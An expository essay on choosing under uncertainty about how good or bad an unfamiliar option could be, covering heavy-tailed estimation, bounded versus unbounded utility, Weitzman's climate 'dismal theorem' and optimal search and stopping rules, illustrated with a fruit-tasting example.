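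Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a floor alone is enough for a lower bound. If no fruit can be worth less than 0, Gaffke's method gives 95 percent confidence that new fruits average at least 0.24. A hidden fruit worth 100 can't make this bound wrong, because it only raises the average. If the floor is −100 instead, the bound drops to about −45. A floor alone gives no useful upper bound, just as a ceiling alone gives no useful lower bound.

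Tasting fruits can refute an assumed range of utilities but never confirm it. If a thousand fruits have all had utilities below 1, the highest possible utility could still be 1 or a million.

### Limits on spread instead of limits on value

Statisticians often prefer to limit how spread out the values are, which allows very good and very bad outcomes if they are rare enough. Assuming only that the variance is finite doesn't help, because every distribution in the table of hidden outcomes has a finite variance. *Can we have it all?* (2025) therefore uses stronger restrictions on the size of deviations from the average to build intervals that are valid in finite samples. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025), only approximate intervals are possible without known bounds, symmetry or a known family of distributions.

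Knowing the actual standard deviation, σ, would be enough to bound the expected utility. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) shows that in large samples, at high confidence, the smallest achievable margin of error is close to σ√(2 ln(1/β)/n), where β is the accepted chance of error and n is the sample size. But a sample can misrepresent the standard deviation just as it can misrepresent the average. The five fruits have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If one fruit in a hundred is worth 100, the true standard deviation is about 9.9, nearly all of it due to a fruit that the person probably hasn't tasted.

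*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) measures how serious this problem is with an "effective sample size", the part of the sample that is useful for estimating the spread. In one example, a minority making up 1.5 percent of the population accounts for about three observations in a sample of 200. Those three determine the average and much of the variance, even though they may look like errors. Similarly, someone who dismissed three extraordinary meals out of 200 as flukes would be estimating the value of only the other 197.

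If the person knows a lower limit on the effective sample size, Hammouda and colleagues can give them an interval of the best possible length. But they prove that this limit can't be learned from the data. An interval that is safe when the effective sample is small must stay long even when the sample is easy to learn from. Their proof again uses two distributions that look identical whenever the rare component doesn't appear.

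*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) states an assumption, called visibility, that excludes badly hidden value while allowing many heavy tails. A sample of about 1/p outcomes may well miss a good outcome that has a small probability p. Visibility requires that, for any such outcome, the value hidden in it is at most a fixed multiple of the ordinary sampling error in the remaining outcomes at that sample size.

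A one-in-a-hundred fruit worth 100 fails this test. The average of 100 tastings of fruits as varied as the five has a sampling error of about 0.016, and the hidden fruit adds about 1 to the true average, roughly 60 times that error. Anyone who assumes visibility with a multiple of 10 therefore rules this fruit out, and could discover the mistake only by finding one. A person who chooses repeatedly can assume larger multiples over time, and Do and Nguyen show that the resulting loss can be modest in the long run, but this offers little to someone with five tastings and one choice.

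### Starting from a guess at the whole distribution

A Bayesian can avoid the theorem by giving up the guarantee that their method works for every distribution. They instead judge how plausible the different distributions are and update those judgments on the observed utilities. The Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, allows this without assuming that the distribution follows a simple formula.

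The person supplies a base distribution G, their first guess at how utilities are spread, and a number c, which measures their confidence in it. After n fruits, the chance that the next utility falls in some range A is

c/(c + n) × G(A) + (number of known utilities in A)/(c + n).

If G has average m, the expected utility of the next fruit is

(c × m + u₁ + ... + uₙ)/(c + n).

The guess therefore counts as c imaginary fruits, each worth m. With c = 1 and five known fruits, the expected utility is (m + 2.25)/6. This is 0.375 if m = 0 and 0.542 if m = 1, so NPUI's two figures are also what two people with these different first guesses would calculate.

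No known utility is above 0.7, so the probability of a new favourite comes entirely from G and not from the second term of the first formula. Suppose one person's G spreads utility evenly from 0 to 1, which makes their expected utility for the next fruit about 0.46. They should keep the 0.7 favourite. Another person uses the same G but reserves a 1 percent chance for a fruit worth 1,000. Their m is about 10.5 and their expected utility for the next fruit is 2.12, so they should give up the favourite to try it. Five ordinary fruits are 95 percent as probable on the second person's view as on the first's, so the evidence hardly favours either view.

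The two people's expected utilities move closer with experience. After 100 ordinary fruits averaging 0.45, they are 0.45 and 0.55. A larger c slows this. If both people had started with c = 20, the second would still expect 2.12 after 100 such fruits. If G has an infinite average, expected utility stays infinite however many ordinary fruits the person eats.

The model also gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next fruit will be worth exactly as much as one of the first five, which is odd for utilities. Statisticians usually fix this by replacing each known value with a narrow curve centred on it. That fills the gaps between the known values, but the chance of a fruit worth 1,000 still comes almost entirely from G. The number of exact repeats in a large sample gives some information about c, but a sample of ordinary fruits can't show what G should look like at much higher values.

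### Extending the tail

Extreme-value theory tries to get the missing part of the distribution from the largest values in the sample. Engineers use it to predict floods worse than any on record, and insurers use it for catastrophic claims. For most standard distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution. Among values above the threshold, the chance of exceeding it by more than x is

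(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a distance of s/|ξ| above the threshold, so there is a ceiling. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/s), which has no ceiling but falls quickly. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and large values become more common as ξ rises. The average amount above the threshold, called the mean excess, is

s/(1 − ξ), if ξ is less than 1.

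When ξ reaches 1, the mean excess is infinite. For the mangosteen, we can set the threshold at the favourite's utility of 0.7 and s at 0.1, keeping the 1 in 6 chance of a new favourite. As in NPUI's lower figure, a mangosteen that isn't a new favourite is assigned the utility at the bottom of its gap, with a floor of 0.

| Tail index ξ | Median new favourite | Average new favourite | Expected utility of the mangosteen |
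|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 10.70 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.80 | infinite | infinite |

The median barely changes from row to row, so a person who found several new favourites worth about 0.8 would have learned little about whether the average was 0.8, 10.7 or infinite.

Bad outcomes can have the same kind of tail, and Martin Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe relies on one. If both the good and the bad tail have an index of 1 or more, expected utility is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined.

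The answer therefore depends on the index ξ, which the person can't determine from five fruits. The estimate uses only values above the threshold, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves two, which exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. With k = 2 and a true index of 0.5, the standard error is more than 1, and the approximation isn't reliable for so few values. Telling an index of 0.9 from 1 by two standard errors takes about 1,400 values above the threshold. If only the top tenth of fruits count, the person would have to eat about 14,000. Lowering the threshold would supply more values, but the formula holds only above a high threshold, and the person can't tell from five fruits whether 0.4 is high enough.

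Heavy tails also make averages slow to learn. Do and Nguyen's results imply that, when the tail index ξ is at least 0.5, the number of trials needed to establish that one option is worse than another by Δ grows like (1/Δ) to the power 1/(1 − ξ). Halving Δ multiplies the trials by 4 when ξ is 0.5, and by 1,024 when ξ is 0.9.

Even with a very precise estimate of ξ, the person would have to assume that the tail follows the same formula beyond the largest value observed. With thousands of fruits, they could check how well the formula fits the observed values, but if one fruit in a million were worth a billion, the fit would probably be the same. A hydrologist who extends a flood curve can at least compare it with the size of the river basin and the amount of water the atmosphere can hold. To make a similar comparison for fruit, the person would need some independent idea of how much a fruit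 could ever matter to them.

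## Fixing a limit on utility in advance

Tasting fruits can't show how good a fruit could ever be, but many decision theorists think the logic of preference sets a limit on utility. They argue that a person whose utility has no upper limit will make contradictory choices when offered certain gambles. The same argument, applied to bad outcomes, gives a lower limit.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

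If utility has no ceiling, some outcome is worth at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on without end. For simplicity, suppose the outcomes are worth exactly these amounts. A stallholder tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The person gets the first outcome if heads comes up on the first toss, the second if it comes up on the second toss, and so on. The expected utility is

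1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is infinite. This is the St Petersburg gamble. The original prizes were sums of money, so people who cared less and less about extra money could escape the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the version with prizes in utility back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

Nobody could stock such a stall, but a single mangosteen is the same kind of gamble if a person's beliefs about its utility have an upper tail with an index of 1 or more.

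In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show that the difficulty doesn't depend on treating infinity as a number. Suppose the game stops after n tosses and gives nothing if heads hasn't come up. That version has an expected utility of exactly n. The full game gives at least as much however the coin falls, and sometimes more, so it must be worth more than n, whatever n is. It is therefore better than every prize it can give, and the person would trade whatever they won for another game.

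Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with Lin, who values money in direct proportion to its amount. Lin holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in dollars. A stranger across town offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket to a second game, played with a different coin. Lin spends $50 on the round trip. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept it however much the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have known before leaving that she would waste the fare.

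Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies to any list of all the ways things could turn out, even an endless one. If one option is at least as good as another in every case on the list, and better in some, it should be better overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result of the stranger's, and the stranger's given any result of her own. The statistician Leonard Savage made the finite version of this principle a foundation of decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting the finite version, such as avoiding foreseeable losses and never paying to remain ignorant, apply equally to endless lists.

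Their principle doesn't quite require a ceiling on utility. Suppose Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance, however small, of going to the aquarium. Her preferences obey the principle, even though no ordinary number is large enough to represent the aquarium's utility. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that preferences of this kind can be represented by lists of bounded numbers, where later numbers matter only if the earlier ones tie. Each place in the list stands for a level of value, so each level has a ceiling, but a new outcome might belong to a higher level than anything the person has known.

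### How Savage's axioms lead to a ceiling

In 1954 Savage published seven axioms from which he derived a person's probabilities and utilities. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. The person must be able to compare all such options, including imaginary ones with infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn (1970) proves in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that these axioms force utility to have a ceiling and a floor.

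The proof starts by assuming that utility has no ceiling. Savage's axioms let the person find separate events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so they can build a St Petersburg gamble. As before, this gamble is better than every outcome. Raising the prize in the first event from 2 to 3 and leaving the others alone makes the gamble better, and the improved gamble is also better than every outcome.

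Under Savage's seventh axiom, an option that is better than every possible outcome of a second option must be at least as good as the second option. Each of the two gambles is better than every outcome of the other, so they must be equally good. But the improved gamble gives a better outcome half the time and the same outcome otherwise, so it must be better. This contradiction shows that utility has a ceiling, and a mirror-image proof shows that it also has a floor.

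Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, reports that Savage had not foreseen this result and discovered it later with Fishburn. Wakker attributes it to the requirement that a person compare every pair of options. If utility is unbounded, some gambles have infinite expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank them all. He relaxes this requirement, keeps Savage's other axioms, and obtains a theory that allows unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms that allow unbounded utility when every gamble under consideration has a finite expected utility.

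*Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, defends a similar revision by comparing it to calculus. Mathematicians define the area under simple curves, extend the definition as far as they can, and accept that the area under some curves is undefined.

These replies are attractive for someone who can't yet compare a mangosteen with familiar fruits. It would be odd to derive a ceiling by assuming they can compare endless lists of imaginary outcomes. But leaving some gambles unranked causes problems too. Lin still has to accept or refuse the swap when the stranger offers it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also point out, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, that a person who gives St Petersburg gambles infinite value can't always be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same chances.

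### Ten times as much for slightly more risk

Accepting a ceiling also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving 10 years. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and they die that night.

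To see what a ceiling does here, suppose that N more years of happy life are worth

M × N/(M + N),

where M is the ceiling. The first few years are then worth about 1 each, and later ones count for less and less. With a ceiling of 100, the trades look like this:

| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
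| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.09 | 9.08 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 50.00 | 49.90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 90.91 | 90.64 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 99.01 | 98.61 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.90 | 99.40 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 99.99 | 99.39 |

The person should refuse the sixth trade, although it offers 900,000 extra years for a 0.1 percent reduction in the chance. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They call it recklessness when utility has no ceiling and a large enough prize can always justify the next trade. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which few decision theorists accept.

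Timidity also affects choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. Someone who thinks that 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling should choose the first gamble. Under the formula above, the extra years are worth about as much as 32 seconds of happy life would be to a person who has had very little, so someone who follows the formula would accept another second of misery for them but not another minute.

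The next case starts with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In an improved version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time, but 1 percent of the time it fails and saves only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer life when the ticket fails. After a thousand improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people, but a failed ticket saves nobody. Each version seems better than the one before, yet a timid person may have to say that the original raffle was at least as good as the final one.

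A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes the value we can add depend on remote events. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be so close to its ceiling that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds this argument less damaging to ceilings than it looks, because the general principle behind it, that things we can't affect should not influence how we rank our options, is also inconsistent with recklessness.

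A lower limit on utility is harder to defend than an upper one. If we reverse the signs in the table, a person should prefer a 99.4 percent chance of a million years of suffering to a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years of it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that later years of a bad life are less bad than earlier ones.

Russell and Isaacs collect examples that defenders of unbounded utility have given. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that if utility has an upper limit, a thousand years of utter happiness must be worth less than a Snickers bar today if the happiness comes far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs note that he assumes the Snickers bar adds the same utility however happy the person will be later.

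A second example avoids that assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a sure dollar for any chance of living extra years, however small the chance, if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they imply that his utility has no upper limit.

Intuitions about large numbers deserve little trust. In one experiment that Russell and Isaacs cite, one group of people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would pay to save 2,000. People who are this insensitive to the number of birds may also be poor judges of 10^80 years. But this weakens the intuition against recklessness as much as the one against timidity.

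Defenders of unbounded utility also cannot reduce these problems by rejecting expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas build a version of the St Petersburg gamble from recklessness alone. For any prize, recklessness implies that there is a second prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble offering all these chances is again better than each of its own prizes. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinitely long happy life to any finite happy life for certain, because they would already prefer the same chance of a long enough finite life.

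Russell and Isaacs end by admitting that they don't know what to think. They consider the arguments for their principle among the strongest in decision theory, but agree that Methuselah's preferences seem fine.

### Two ceilings, two answers

The St Petersburg argument and Fishburn's proof work the same way whether the ceiling on utility is 100 or 10^100, but the choice between a familiar option and a new one can depend on how high the ceiling is.

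Suppose a patient can have a standard treatment that gives seven more years of happy life, or a new one that gives five years with a probability of 99 percent and 1,000 years with a probability of 1 percent. The same formula gives these expected utilities:

| | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 6.54 | 6.95 |
| New treatment | 5.62 | 9.93 |

The patient should choose the standard treatment if the ceiling is lower and the new treatment if it is higher. Both utility functions satisfy every argument for a limit.

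The patient can hardly find out from ordinary choices which function is theirs. Suppose they are asked how many certain years would be exactly as good as an even gamble between five and seven years. The answer is 5.991 years if the ceiling is 100 and 5.999 years if it is 1,000. This difference of about three days is far too small for anyone to notice in their own preferences, yet the values the two functions give to 1,000 years differ by a factor of more than five.

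### Weitzman's climate catastrophe

Economists met this problem when they tried to value global warming more extreme than anything a human society has lived through. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) estimated that doubling greenhouse gas levels would have about a 5 percent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1 percent chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 published studies and an allowance for gases that warming itself would release, and he described them as crude guesses.

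The harm from such warming is also uncertain. Most economic models of the time multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming in degrees, and chose the number a to fit a small loss at two or three degrees. Weitzman objected that economists used this formula mainly because it was familiar, and he preferred e^(−bT²) for high temperatures. If both formulas put the loss at 2 percent for 2.5°C of warming, at 20°C the first leaves people with 43 percent of their consumption and the second with 27 percent. Economists can't tell which formula is right from the modest losses they might observe.

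Weitzman's main argument concerns marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. He begins with a standard utility function in which marginal utility is

C^(−η),

where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the value he uses in his examples, halving consumption makes a little extra four times as valuable. As C approaches zero, utility falls without limit, so this function has no floor.

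If Y is the natural logarithm of C, marginal utility can also be written as

e^(−ηY),

so it grows exponentially as Y falls. Whenever Y drops by 1, consumption shrinks to 37 percent of what it was, and with η = 2 marginal utility rises about 7.4 times. The average of this quantity, after discounting for the delay, tells us how much a person should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

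Suppose Y follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If we know both, the average marginal utility is

e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With μ = 0, s = 0.5 and η = 2, this is about 1.65. Uncertainty makes extra future consumption worth more than it would be if people were sure of staying at today's level, but the figure is modest. Extreme losses add almost nothing to it because a normal curve falls faster than marginal utility grows.

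In practice, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Weitzman treats each scientific or economic study as one observation. A person who is unsure of s must average over many normal curves, some narrow and some wide. With a standard starting assumption about s, the result is a Student's t curve. It resembles a normal curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. Marginal utility grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. Further observations never make it finite. Weitzman credits John Geweke with first setting out this example in 2001.

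The average is infinite because of consumption levels very far down the tail. Suppose the person has ten observations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each level of consumption contributes to the average according to the height of the t curve multiplied by marginal utility. This product is 0.9 at 37 percent of today's consumption and falls to 0.03 at 0.7 percent. It then rises as consumption falls further, passing 100,000 at about two billionths of today's level.

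### A floor at the value of a life

Nobody could survive on two billionths of today's consumption. Weitzman therefore adds a lowest possible level, D, which stands for death. Everything at or below D has a utility of 0. With η = 2, the utility of any higher level C is

1/D − 1/C.

He sets D using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept in return for small risks of dying. If that value is λ years' worth of consumption, a person wants an extra λ/10,000 of a year's consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. With λ = 100, roughly what studies of individuals suggest, that is 1 percent of a year's consumption. With η = 2, the floor is then

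D = 1/(1 + λ),

or about 1 percent of today's consumption.

This is a clever way to assign a number to death, which nobody can describe from experience. As in a reference lottery, people's choices about small risks of death imply how bad they think it is. But these choices concern one person's death, whereas Weitzman needs the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth. He says only that λ is then presumably much larger than 100.

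The answer is very sensitive to λ. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe that would end everyone's life. If q is the chance, these formulas imply that people should be willing to give up a share of their consumption equal to

qλ/(1 + qλ)

to remove the risk.

| λ | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
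| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman himself gives the 83 percent figure. He also thinks we can hope to know λ only to within about a factor of ten, so the difference between giving up a third of everything and giving up five sixths of it is within the margin of error.

His "dismal theorem" puts the point in general terms. However many observations people have, the average marginal utility grows without limit as λ does. It applies to a wide range of curves, not just the normal. The reverse is also true, as Weitzman points out. If we fix λ first and then collect enough observations, the average settles at its correct value. What matters in practice is how much people know compared with how low the floor is. The next table shows this for a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average of no growth:

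| Lowest possible consumption | Average marginal utility, standard deviation known | Estimated from ten observations | Estimated from three observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 1.65 | 2.1 | 24 |
| 0.1% of today's | 1.65 | 2.2 | about 540 |
| One millionth of today's | 1.65 | about 75 | about 59 million |

Lowering the floor from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes extra future consumption more than 20 times as valuable when there are three observations, but hardly matters when there are ten.

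### The dispute over the theorem

Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The column for ten observations supports him, because the average becomes enormous only if the floor is far below what a person could survive on. With η = 2 and no floor, the utility function also implies, absurdly, that people should give up almost everything they have to remove any chance of zero consumption, whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion.

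The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and that once it has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one. In a simplified example, a limit reverses the ranking of two risks. The first is a 5 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and the second is a 1 percent chance that it falls to a hundredth. With η = 2, marginal utility is 100 in the first disaster and 10,000 in the second, so the first risk adds 5 to average marginal utility and the second adds 100. If marginal utility can never exceed 100, the first still adds 5 but the second adds only 1.

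Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that it is easy to get a finite number instead of infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but the size of that number then depends on a limit that nobody understands well. Pindyck's point can serve as an example, since the less likely disaster matters more with one limit and less with another. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details of his model.

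Weitzman thinks the only proper way to avoid the problem is to have strong independent reasons for believing that the total damage is limited. He finds such reasons, or at least good evidence about the odds, for some other possible disasters. Astronomers know a lot about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Genetically modified crops have to compete with wild plants that have been through millions of years of natural selection. In his view, nothing comparable limits what a sudden, unprecedented release of greenhouse gases could do. Much of his disagreement with Nordhaus is therefore about whether knowledge of extreme warming is closer to the column for ten observations or the one for three.

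Antony Millner reviewed the debate in 2013 and concluded that only the criticisms of Weitzman's utility function held up. But he thought they led to the harder question of how a society should value a catastrophe. He showed that some ways of combining people's utilities make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society, even if each person's utility has a floor.

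## Repeated choice when the best possible reward is unknown

Thirty years before his article on climate catastrophe, Weitzman studied a problem in which the extreme outcomes of interest are good ones. A person can test unfamiliar options one at a time and drop the bad ones, and must decide which to test first and when to stop. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have since studied many versions of this problem. Some of their rules work without assuming a limit on how good an option can be, but these rules have weaker guarantees than those that assume a limit.

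### Which option to test first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. She knows how likely each possible reward is in each box, but has to pay a fee to open a box. She can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

Each box has a reservation price, z. This is the certain reward that Pandora would find exactly as good as opening the box with that same reward to fall back on. If opening a box takes no time, z is the solution of

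c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the fee and x is the reward in the box. The right side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counted as 0 when it falls short. Weitzman proved that Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next. She should stop when her best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

Suppose a gardener has room for one fruit tree and can always plant a familiar fruit worth 0.7. Getting a new fruit to taste lowers their utility by 0.02. A new kind of pear is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.6, so its reservation price z solves 0.02 = 0.5 × (0.9 − z), which gives 0.86. A mangosteen has a 1 percent chance of being worth 4 and is otherwise worth 0, so 0.02 = 0.01 × (4 − z), which gives 2. The gardener should taste the mangosteen first because its reservation price is higher, even though its expected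 utility is only 0.04 and the pear's is 0.75. The mangosteen will probably be worth 0, but the gardener will then have lost only 0.02 and can still try the pear.

Suppose a box holds a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing. If the expected reward pR is larger than the fee c, the box's reservation price is R − c/p, which is R − 2 for the mangosteen. In that case, raising R by 1 adds 0.01 to the mangosteen's expected utility but 1 to its reservation price. If pR is smaller than the fee, the reservation price is pR − c, which is below 0.

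| Worth of a wonderful mangosteen | Expected utility | Reservation price | What the gardener should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Never taste it |
| 2.8 | 0.028 | 0.8 | Taste it only if the pear disappoints |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2 | Taste it first |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | Taste it first |

The order of search is therefore even more sensitive to the best possible reward than a single choice is. If the upper tail of the gardener's beliefs about a fruit has an index of 1 or more, the average excess is infinite for every z. The gardener should then taste that fruit, no matter how good their best discovery so far is.

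In Weitzman's example, a company needs one of two new technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 percent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because the best plan that does so is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. A version of the formula that allows for delay gives omega a reservation price of about 58.0 and alpha about 55.8. The advantage is small, but Weitzman concluded that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation."

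Rewards below z do not affect the reservation price. A mangosteen that is worth −50 when it is bad has the same reservation price as one that is worth 0, because the gardener can decline to plant it. This holds only if tasting the fruit reveals that it is bad without causing the loss.

Weitzman listed other conditions for his rule. If Pandora can open only some of the boxes, choosing them in order of reservation price may not be best. For example, the company should pick alpha if it has time for only one project. The boxes must also be independent, so that a good mangosteen doesn't help predict whether dragon fruit will be good. Otherwise, he wrote, the best strategy could be very complicated.

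### Learning about prices while shopping

People facing something new usually don't know how likely each reward is, as Pandora does. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied shoppers who pay for each price quotation and cannot return to an earlier one. If they know the distribution of prices, they should accept any price below a fixed limit, so a store sells less when it raises its price, and shoppers hold out for lower prices when searching becomes cheaper. When prices vary more, shoppers also hold out for lower prices and spend less in total.

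Rothschild then supposed that shoppers start with a guess about the distribution of prices and update it by Bayes' rule after each quotation. As they see more high prices, they usually become more willing to accept one, and after some finite number of visits they will accept any price. A lower search cost still makes them more selective, whatever they believed at the start.

The other results can fail, because a person who is still learning may accept one fruit but reject a better one. Suppose a person is in one of two fruit markets but doesn't know which. In one, every fruit is worth 0.4. In the other, half the fruits are worth 0.6 and half are worth 1. Each further fruit costs 0.05, and the person must take or leave each one on the spot. If the first fruit is worth 0.4, they know they won't find anything better, so they should take it. If it is worth 0.6, they should reject it, because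 the next one will be worth 0.8 on average.

Rothschild proved that such reversals cannot happen if the shopper's starting guess is a Dirichlet distribution, the finite counterpart of the Dirichlet process. The other results then still hold. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices also remain optimal in problems like Pandora's for a large class of learning rules.

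But Rothschild's shoppers know every possible price and are unsure only how common each one is. For utilities, that list has to include the best possible outcome. Suppose the gardener thinks a new fruit can be worth only 0.3, 0.7 or 4, and starts as if they had already tasted one of each. After k ordinary fruits (worth 0.3 or 0.7), the chance that the next is worth 4 is 1/(k + 3). If each taste lowers utility by 0.1 and they can always go back to a 0.7 fruit, they should give up after about 30 ordinary fruits. If the highest value on the list is 40 instead, they should continue for about 390, so how long they should keep tasting depends on the maximum they assumed.

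### When past values help no more than ranks

Some rules for choosing work without a list of the possible rewards or an upper limit on them. Suppose n fruits arrive one at a time in random order, and a person must take or leave each before seeing the next. The person can pass over the first 37 percent and then take the first fruit that is better than all of those. This rule requires only ranking the fruits seen so far, and it gives the person a probability of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of getting the best one. It is the classic solution to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and wants to hire the best.

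In *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) study how well a person can do if they care about the value of what they take and not just about getting the best. The n values are independent, nonnegative draws from one distribution. They compare the person's average result with the expected maximum, which is what someone who could foresee all n values would get on average.

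If the person knows the distribution, they can always get at least 74.5 percent of the expected maximum. If they don't, the secretary rule guarantees 1/e of it, or about 37 percent, because it picks the maximum with at least that probability. Correa and colleagues proved that, for long sequences, no rule can guarantee a larger share, even though the secretary rule ignores the sizes of the values and the calculation leaves out what it gains by taking the second best.

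The case of two fruits shows why the sizes of the values don't help. For each value the first fruit could have, the person's rule gives a chance of stopping there. These chances all lie between 0 and 1, so if the possible values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, infinitely many of the chances must be very close to a single number. If both fruits have values that give those chances, the rule stops at the first fruit with almost the same probability whatever its value is. For longer sequences, Correa and colleagues used a theorem by Frank Ramsey to show that, for any given rule, there is an infinite set of values whose sizes have almost no effect on the chance of stopping, except by determining whether a fruit is the best so far.

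They then built a distribution from such a set. With n fruits, each has a 1 in n² chance of being worth u, which is at least n³ times any other value. With 100 fruits, u appears in about 1 percent of sequences and is at least a million times any other value. Nearly all of the expected maximum comes from those sequences, so the person's average result depends almost entirely on whether they pick u when it appears. On these values, the person's rule can do no better than a rule based on ranks, which succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

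A rule that stops at the first value a million times larger than any before it would do well if the other values were close together. But the other values could also be a million times apart, and the rule would then stop at the first ordinary improvement. As in Bahadur and Savage's theorem, the rule has to work for every distribution, and a rare and enormous value again makes it fail.

Knowing the general shape of the distribution may not help either. Correa and colleagues mention an older result about the chance of picking the best of many values. Someone who knows the distribution has about a 58 percent chance, but someone who knows only that the values are spread evenly between two unknown limits can't be sure of a chance above 1/e, or about 37 percent. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (2020) reports a similar result for the expected maximum. For some lists of possible distributions, even a person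 who knows the whole list and the correct probability of each distribution can't be sure of an average reward above 1/e of the expected maximum.

### What earlier samples add

A person who has already seen enough values from the same distribution can get a better guarantee. If the number of these earlier samples becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, the best guarantee is still 1/e. With n − 1 samples, it rises to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

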